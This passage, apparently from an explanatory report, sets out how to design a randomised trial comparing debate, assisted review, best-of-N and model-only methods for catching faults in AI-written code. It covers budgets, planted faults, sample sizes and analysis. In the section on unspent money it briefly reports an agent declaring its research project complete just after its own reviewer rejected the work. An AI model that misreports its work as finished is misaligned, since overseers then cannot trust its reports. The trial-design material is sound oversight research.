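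*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues against trials of this kind. It says that studies of how much AI helps people should aim for a detailed description of what participants do rather than statistical power, because regulators and designers do not yet need a yes-or-no answer. The company does need one, since it has to choose a method. Description is still useful in a pilot, where it might show that judges skip the debate and go straight to the code.

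### The outcome and the budgets

Each item is a task description and a program that a model wrote for it. Judges in every arm see both, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, so debate can't win merely by showing its judges text that judges in other arms don't see. The judge either approves the program or reports a fault. A verdict is correct if the judge approves a sound program or names the actual fault in a faulty one.

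*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to fix one main outcome before they start. The company chooses the share of correct verdicts as its main outcome. It will also report faults caught and false alarms separately, because counting only the faults caught would reward judges who rejected everything.

Best-of-N sampling has to be adapted to sample reviews, because new programs would replace the one under review. The model reviews the same program N times, another model scores the reviews, and a person spends a few minutes checking the highest-scoring one. A company that only wanted a working program could sample new programs instead, but it would then have to measure every arm by how often the final program works.

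At a wage of $60 an hour, each dollar buys one minute of a judge's time. The budgets for the five arms, excluding fixed costs, might be:

| Arm | $10 per program | $20 per program | $50 per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided review | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Assisted review | 9 minutes, $1 of inference | 19 minutes, $1 | 48 minutes, $2 |
| Debate | 8 minutes, $2 | 15 minutes, $5 | 40 minutes, $10 |
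| Best-of-N and a short check | 4 minutes, $6 | 5 minutes, $15 | 20 minutes, $30 |
| Model alone | Up to $10 | Up to $20 | Up to $50 |

The company also has to decide how large a gain would matter. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), which outlines a four-condition trial of AI advice for accountants, says researchers must decide the smallest improvement that matters and how much added time is acceptable before choosing a sample size. Suppose debate costs $40,000 more to set up than its rivals, the company will check 20,000 programs, and each wrong verdict costs $40. A gain of five percentage points in accuracy would save $2 per program, just enough to cover the extra set-up cost, so the trial should be able to detect a gain of that size.

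### Programs with known faults

The company needs programs that it already knows to be sound or faulty. McAleese and colleagues used two kinds of fault in their study of code critics. Some were mistakes that ChatGPT had made and a person had noticed, so they were realistic but easier for people to find. Contractors planted the others by editing ChatGPT's code, and described each one as if they had caught it in a code review. These were harder to find and more serious, but less like the mistakes a model makes. A trial can use both kinds and report the results separately.

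The contractors also checked that a critic model missed each planted fault in at least one of three attempts. This made the faults subtler, which suited training a critic, but in a comparison of methods the same check would handicap the arms that rely on a similar model. Choosing faults that hurried people had missed would likewise handicap unaided review. The company should therefore select its programs without trying them on any of the models or judges in the trial.

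Very easy faults waste money because every method finds them. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five planted textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. For faults that depended on knowledge of a particular field, AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. A pilot can identify which types of fault are too easy. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) helps in choosing the mix of faults. The most frequently reported are functional faults, where the program does the wrong thing, and stability faults, such as crashes.

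Correct programs need the same care, because a faulty test can mark them as wrong, as happened with BigCodeBench. Medical trials often use independent experts to establish the right answers, and *G4 & the balanced metric family* notes that these experts stay separate from the people being tested. In the code trial, two software engineers who are not judges could confirm every answer.

### A realistic share of faults

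People miss more faults when faults are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Cancer was present in about 1% of all cases in that period, and the radiologists missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings also differed in other ways, but laboratory results show the same pattern. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

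Researchers often include more positive cases than normal to save money. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, for instance, used 500 mammograms, half of them with cancer, because a balanced set is efficient and less of a burden on readers. This is reasonable if the higher share affects every method equally, which is doubtful for debate because one debater always alleges a fault. That might keep judges alert when faults are rare, or teach them to ignore allegations.

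If 25% of the company's AI-written programs are faulty, the trial can use that share directly. If the true share were 1%, the company would need about 100 programs to get each faulty one. It could instead run the main trial at 25% and slip some known faults into its ordinary reviews as a check. In either case, judges should not know the share, and it should vary a little between batches so that they can't work it out by counting.

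### Choosing the judges

In this trial, a trained non-expert is someone who has taken a programming course and passed the company's entry test but has never worked as a programmer. The contractors in the study by McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review an item. At $60 an hour, each review would cost $50. A $20 budget therefore suits only fairly short programs, and the pilot has to show that judges can at least read them in the time available.

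The same $20 would buy 6 minutes 40 seconds from an engineer who charges $180 an hour. If only the debate arm could use an engineer for its final verdict, nobody would know whether the debate or the engineer had caused any difference in results. The main trial should therefore use only non-experts' time in every arm. A company that could hire engineers should add an arm in which an engineer reviews each program alone for $20, since the best simple alternative to debate may be a better reviewer.

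The number of judges matters as much as the number of programs. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a randomised study in which five people, with and without AI agents, tried to reproduce the results of 20 papers. The benefit from AI was statistically significant, but the study was too small to show whether that benefit differed between fields. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general. The code trial will need many more judges, as the sample-size calculation shows.

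### Random assignment

Every method should be tested on every program, so that none gets easier programs by chance. But a judge who has already seen a program may remember the fault. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, radiology studies often have the same person read the same case with both methods, at least a month apart. A fault that a debater has spelled out is probably easier to remember than a shadow on a scan, so in the code trial each program goes to four different judges, one for each method that uses people.

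The company could assign each judge to one method or have every judge use all four. Suppose judges' accuracy varies with a standard deviation of eight points. With ten judges per method, chance differences between the groups would give the comparison a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{8^2}{10}+\frac{8^2}{10}} \approx 3.6 \text{ points}$$

even with unlimited programs. A true gain of five points could easily disappear in that noise. If every judge uses every method, a good judge raises all four scores and the differences between judges largely cancel.

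The disadvantage is that one method can affect how judges use the next. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people solved logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Without time pressure, people who received a random mixture over-relied on advice shown before they answered more than people who always received that kind of help. The company can reduce such effects by having judges complete one method before starting another, in random order. It can also compare the methods on each judge's first batch alone, before any carry-over is possible. That comparison is noisier, but a result very different from the full trial's would be a warning of carry-over.

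Time budgets are harder to mix for a single judge. When Swaroop and colleagues switched a timer on and off between five-minute blocks, people who had worked under time pressure behaved much the same after the timer was switched off. Each judge should therefore work at only one time budget.

The company can test judges' programming skill and experience with AI before assignment, then spread strong and weak judges evenly across budgets and orders. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommend this for trials with fewer than 500 people. They also recommend using the same interface in every arm, with only the AI features switched off for unaided review. If only debate judges had a button for running the program, a difference in results might be due to the button rather than the debate.

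The people who mark the judges' fault reports need not know which reports came from debates, though the judges themselves will. McAleese and colleagues hid the source of each critique from the raters. They also did not let anyone rate their own work in the evaluation, because contractors tended to rate it too highly. The company should also remove phrases that reveal a debate, such as "as the second debater noted", from the reports before marking.

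Unaided judges may be tempted to ask a chatbot. The company can block access and keep screen records, but it should keep judges who cheat in the main analysis, because without them the remaining judges may differ from those in the other arms. The guidelines recommend analysing people in the arm they were assigned to, with a second analysis that accounts for who complied.

### Equal practice and equal tuning

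Every judge should get the same amount of practice with each method, since experience alone removed the advantage of quotations in the Google DeepMind study of factual ratings. The practice programs should contain the same share of faults as the trial. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which short bursts of searching with frequent targets and feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards but also increased false alarms. Practising on many faulty programs just before one arm of the trial could have a similar effect.

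The company might allow each arm 40 hours of a researcher's time, $1,000 of inference and the same 100 pilot programs. In the debate arm, the researcher would use these to adjust the debaters' instructions and the number of rounds. In the best-of-N arm, the researcher would improve the scoring model's prompt and decide how to divide the money between reviews and scoring. Unaided review has no prompt to improve, so the researcher could spend the 40 hours writing a better checklist for the reviewers.

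The allowance matters because a better judge prompt halved debate's apparent advantage in one of Elasky and colleagues' code experiments. Once tuning ends, the company should publish its analysis plan and freeze the instructions and model versions. Without fixed versions, a provider's update halfway through the trial would change some arms and not others.

### Time caps and free time

The simplest time limit gives every judge the same number of minutes, but this puts methods with long transcripts at a disadvantage. At 240 words a minute, a 2,000-word debate takes more than eight minutes to read. Under a ten-minute cap, the debate judge would have less than two minutes to examine the program, while the unaided judge would have all ten.

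Removing the cap creates the opposite problem. Suppose debate judges take 25 minutes and unaided judges take 15, and each extra minute adds half a percentage point of accuracy. Debate would appear to gain five points even if the arguments were useless. Logging the minutes shows the difference in time, but adjusting for it afterwards can't reliably remove its effect on accuracy. People spend longer on difficult programs, so long reviews may be less accurate than short ones even though extra time helps.

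Time pressure can also change which kind of help looks best. In a second experiment, with 316 people, Swaroop and colleagues assigned each person to work with or without time pressure. Under pressure, people who saw the AI's advice before answering over-relied on it more and answered faster than those in the other conditions. The researchers did not see this difference without time pressure. A tight time limit could therefore help assisted review when the assistant is right and hurt it when the assistant is wrong.

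Shorter reviews may still be better value. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review, describes an experiment on manual testing in which people under time pressure found fewer defects overall but more per unit of time. In an experiment on reviewing software requirements, people under pressure also found more defects per unit of time, with no significant fall in the total. If a company can spread its judges over more programs, a method that looks poor in 50-minute reviews may be the best value in ten-minute ones.

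Stated limits affect models too. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design when its instructions gave it eight hours instead of four, although 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four. The verdict a judge or model gives ten minutes into a 20-minute session is therefore a poor guide to the verdict they would give under a ten-minute limit. The company has to test each budget in separate runs and describe the limit in the same words in every arm.

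Testing two or three budgets shows whether a result depends on the budget chosen. *TML-Bench* (2026) tests data-science agents with limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds, because producing a quick baseline and improving it over time are different abilities. Rankings can change between budgets. *Infrathon* (2026) gave six models up to 24 hours on each of 25 computing tasks. GPT-6 Astra ranked first after a quarter of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken it by the halfway point.

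In the same benchmark, the results for best-of-N depended on program size. With equal computation, the best of four short runs achieved 102.6% of the score of one long run on the smallest components, but 77.3% on whole systems. The company should therefore include a range of program sizes and report the results for each.

The company in the hypothetical trial therefore caps spending at the amounts in the budget table and logs active and idle time. Judges who run out of time give their best verdict, and the company counts it. Dropping unfinished reviews would remove the hardest programs from the slowest method's results.

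### Unspent money

Both people and models may stop early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents spent less than half of their API budgets, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the work again. *Infrathon* prompted agents to continue when they stopped early, and in three selected runs this raised the score by 7.3% to 24.8%.

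The company can set a rule in advance for how the model-based parts of each arm spend any leftover budget. Best-of-N can draw more reviews, and the debate can run the program to check a disputed claim. But longer runs do not always help. In *OWE-Bench*, some agents kept working after reaching their best aircraft design and submitted a worse one, so the rule should let a model keep an earlier answer.

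Extra minutes are less useful to a judge who has finished. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets. A better rule is to let judges carry unused minutes over to harder programs in the same batch, as long as the average time per program stays within the limit.

The results should report any unspent budget. If unaided judges matched debate after spending only $12 of their $20, that would be stronger evidence against debate than a tie in which both spent the full amount. The saving would count in debate's favour if it did as well as unaided judges while spending less.

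### The model on its own

The fifth arm uses no human judges. The strongest model used in any other arm reviews each program, with up to $20 of inference, and gives the verdict. The company should also report the accuracy of a single verdict from the same model, which might cost only a few cents.

The model-only arm shows whether the human judges improve on the model, which they failed to do in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues. If it wins here too, the company still has to decide whether to trust the model. The trial can help by showing how often judges in each arm caught faults the model missed.

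### How many programs

When two methods judge the same programs, those on which both are right or both are wrong say nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements matter. If *ψ* is the share of programs on which exactly one method is right, and *δ* is the difference in accuracy, the number of programs needed for 80% power at the 5% level is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{\psi}+0.84\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

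Power is the chance of getting a significant result if the difference is real. If the methods disagree on 25% of programs and differ in accuracy by five percentage points, the trial needs about 780 programs (*n*). The company could then expect about 195 disagreements, with debate right in 117 and its rival right in 78. If the methods disagreed on 40% of programs, the trial would need about 1,250, so the company should estimate the disagreement rate, *ψ*, in its pilot.

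The formula treats every verdict as if it came from the same judge. In fact, some people will benefit more from debate than others, and a different group of judges would give a different average gain. If the gain varies between judges with standard deviation *σ*, and *J* judges each use both methods, the requirement becomes roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\psi-\delta^2}{(\delta/2.8)^2-\sigma^2/J}$$

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. Suppose *σ* is six points.

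| Judges | Programs needed |
|---|---|
| 80 | About 900 |
| 40 | About 1,080 |
| 20 | About 1,780 |
| 12 | About 13,000 |
| 11 | No number is enough |

Hillis and Schartz used a study of heart scans as their pilot and calculated that five radiologists would need to read 213 cases to detect a given difference. If the conclusion had to hold only for those five radiologists, 126 cases would be enough. With three radiologists, even 2,000 cases would not support a conclusion about radiologists in general.

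With 40 judges and 1,080 programs, the four human arms need 4,320 verdicts. Each judge gives 108 verdicts, 27 with each method, which takes about 27 hours. The verdicts cost $86,400, and the model-only arm adds at most $21,600. At budgets of $10 and $50 per verdict, the company could limit the test to debate and the rival that did best at that budget in the pilot. Using 20 new judges and 300 programs at each budget would add $36,000. The difference between the two methods would be measured to within about plus or minus six points, which is precise enough to detect a large reversal but not a small one.

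Of the 1,080 programs, 270 are faulty. On those alone, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points in the share of faults caught, assuming similar disagreement and variation between judges. Detecting a five-point difference would take 1,080 faulty programs, or 4,320 in all. A company that cares mainly about missed faults would need to plan for 4,320 programs or accept a less precise answer.

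### Analysing the verdicts

The usual analysis is a mixed model, which estimates the effect of each method while allowing judges and programs to vary:

$$\log\frac{P_{ijm}}{1-P_{ijm}} = \beta_m + u_j + v_i + w_{jm}$$

Here *P* is the chance that judge *j* is right about program *i* with method *m*. The term *β* is the effect of the method, *u* is the judge's general ability, *v* is how easy the program is, and *w* is how well that method suits that judge. Leaving out *w* would make the result look more certain than it is.

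Recchia and colleagues had planned to use such models, letting both participants and questions vary, but some did not converge on an answer, so they also reported simpler ones. The company should choose a fallback before seeing the data, such as resampling the judges and programs at random many times to see how much the difference between methods changes.

To claim that debate beats the best simple alternative, the company has to show that it beats all three alternatives. It can test each comparison at the 5% level, because the claim fails if any one comparison fails. Requiring all three to succeed lowers the trial's power. If each comparison has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed may be not much above 50%. If the company would announce a win over any one alternative, it needs a stricter level for each comparison, because it has three chances of a false positive.

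The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommend a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, because early studies set precedents and researchers can analyse their data in many ways. This would raise the basic requirement from 780 programs to about 1,330. A company choosing a tool for itself can reasonably accept the 5% threshold, but researchers who want others to rely on their result have good reason to run the larger trial.

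### When the difference is not significant

A non-significant result doesn't show that two methods are equal. In the heart-scan study, one type of scan scored 0.044 higher than the other on a scale where 1 is perfect, with p = 0.0517. The 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 0.088. Hillis and Schartz explain that a researcher who considers a difference of 0.08 important could not say whether the true difference was important or negligible.

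To show that two methods are practically equal, the company has to choose a margin in advance and test whether the difference lies inside it. In the standard test at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval has to fall within the margin. Suppose debate scores one point higher than assisted review. With the planned numbers of judges and programs, the interval runs from about −1.9 to +3.9 points, which is enough to show equivalence within a margin of five points but not three.

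The trial has to be large enough for this test too. If the two methods were equal, the planned trial would have about a 75% chance of showing that they differ by less than five points, but only about a 2% chance of showing that they differ by less than three.

If debate turned out to be cheaper than assisted review, the company would need to know only that debate was not much less accurate. It could check this with a non-inferiority test. With a five-point margin, debate passes if the lower end of the confidence interval for its accuracy minus that of assisted review is above −5 points. If the two are in fact equally accurate, this test needs about as many programs as detecting a five-point gain.

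### Matched human references

The code trial has known answers, but some qualities of a program, such as readability, have no answer key. Researchers often compare a model's ratings of these qualities with the median rating from a panel of people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can give the model an unfair advantage.

In one data set used by He and colleagues, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. Mistral Large's ratings had an agreement of 0.28 with the students' median, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students' agreement with one another was only 0.23, so the model seemed to do better than a person. But a median smooths out individual quirks, which makes it easier to agree with than a single person's rating. The researchers therefore compared each student with the median of the other eight. Human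 agreement rose to 0.40, so the model no longer seemed to do better.

GPT-4 had a similar lead on contested commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe a change to code. When rating how well these messages explained the reason for a change, it scored 0.63 and people scored 0.40. In the matched comparison, people scored 0.57, and the remaining difference was not significant.

Choosing items because people disagree about them also distorts the comparison. On code summaries where the three raters all differed, GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43. He et al. then put one of the raters in the model's place and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed. That rater had a similar lead, of 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. Because the items are selected for disagreement between the baseline raters, almost anyone else will look better than they do.

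An oversight trial needs the same precautions. If the company compares a model with people on readability, it should score both against the same kind of reference, and no person's own rating should be part of the reference used to score them. If it wants separate results for difficult programs, it should use the pilot to identify them. If it instead picks the programs that unaided judges got wrong in the trial, unaided review will do badly on them by construction. The company should also compare individuals with individuals and panels with panels, because a vote among five debate judges has an advantage over one unaided judge that doesn't come from debate.

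### What to report

The guidelines for randomised trials include a template for stating a result, which names the people and task, the size of the effect and its uncertainty, the comparison and the limits. In the invented trial, the main finding might be: "Among trained non-experts checking short AI-written programs at $20 each, debate raised correct verdicts by four points compared with assisted review (95% confidence interval: 0.5 to 7.5). Other budgets, longer programs and newer models need separate evidence." To support a statement like this, a report should give:

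- the source of the programs, how the researchers established the right answers, and the share of faulty programs
- the judges' skills, training, pay and number, with the entry test and everyone who dropped out or whom the researchers excluded
- how the researchers assigned judges and programs, and in what order judges used the methods
- the exact instructions, model versions and interface for every arm, with the hours, inference and pilot programs spent on tuning each one
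- planned and actual spending per program, divided into minutes by skill grade, tokens by model and type, and elapsed time, with wages and the date of the price list
- fixed costs and the number of programs over which a user would spread them
- correct verdicts, faults caught and false alarms for every arm, including the model alone, at every budget
- results on the programs that the model itself judged wrongly
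- the difference from each rival with its confidence interval, and how much the gain varied between judges
- the smallest difference that mattered and any equivalence margin, both fixed before the trial, with the sample-size calculation
- the human reference for any quality without an answer key, and how the researchers chose any subset of difficult programs
- departures from the published plan, who paid for the trial, and the anonymised verdicts and time logs, so that others can repeat the analysis at their own prices
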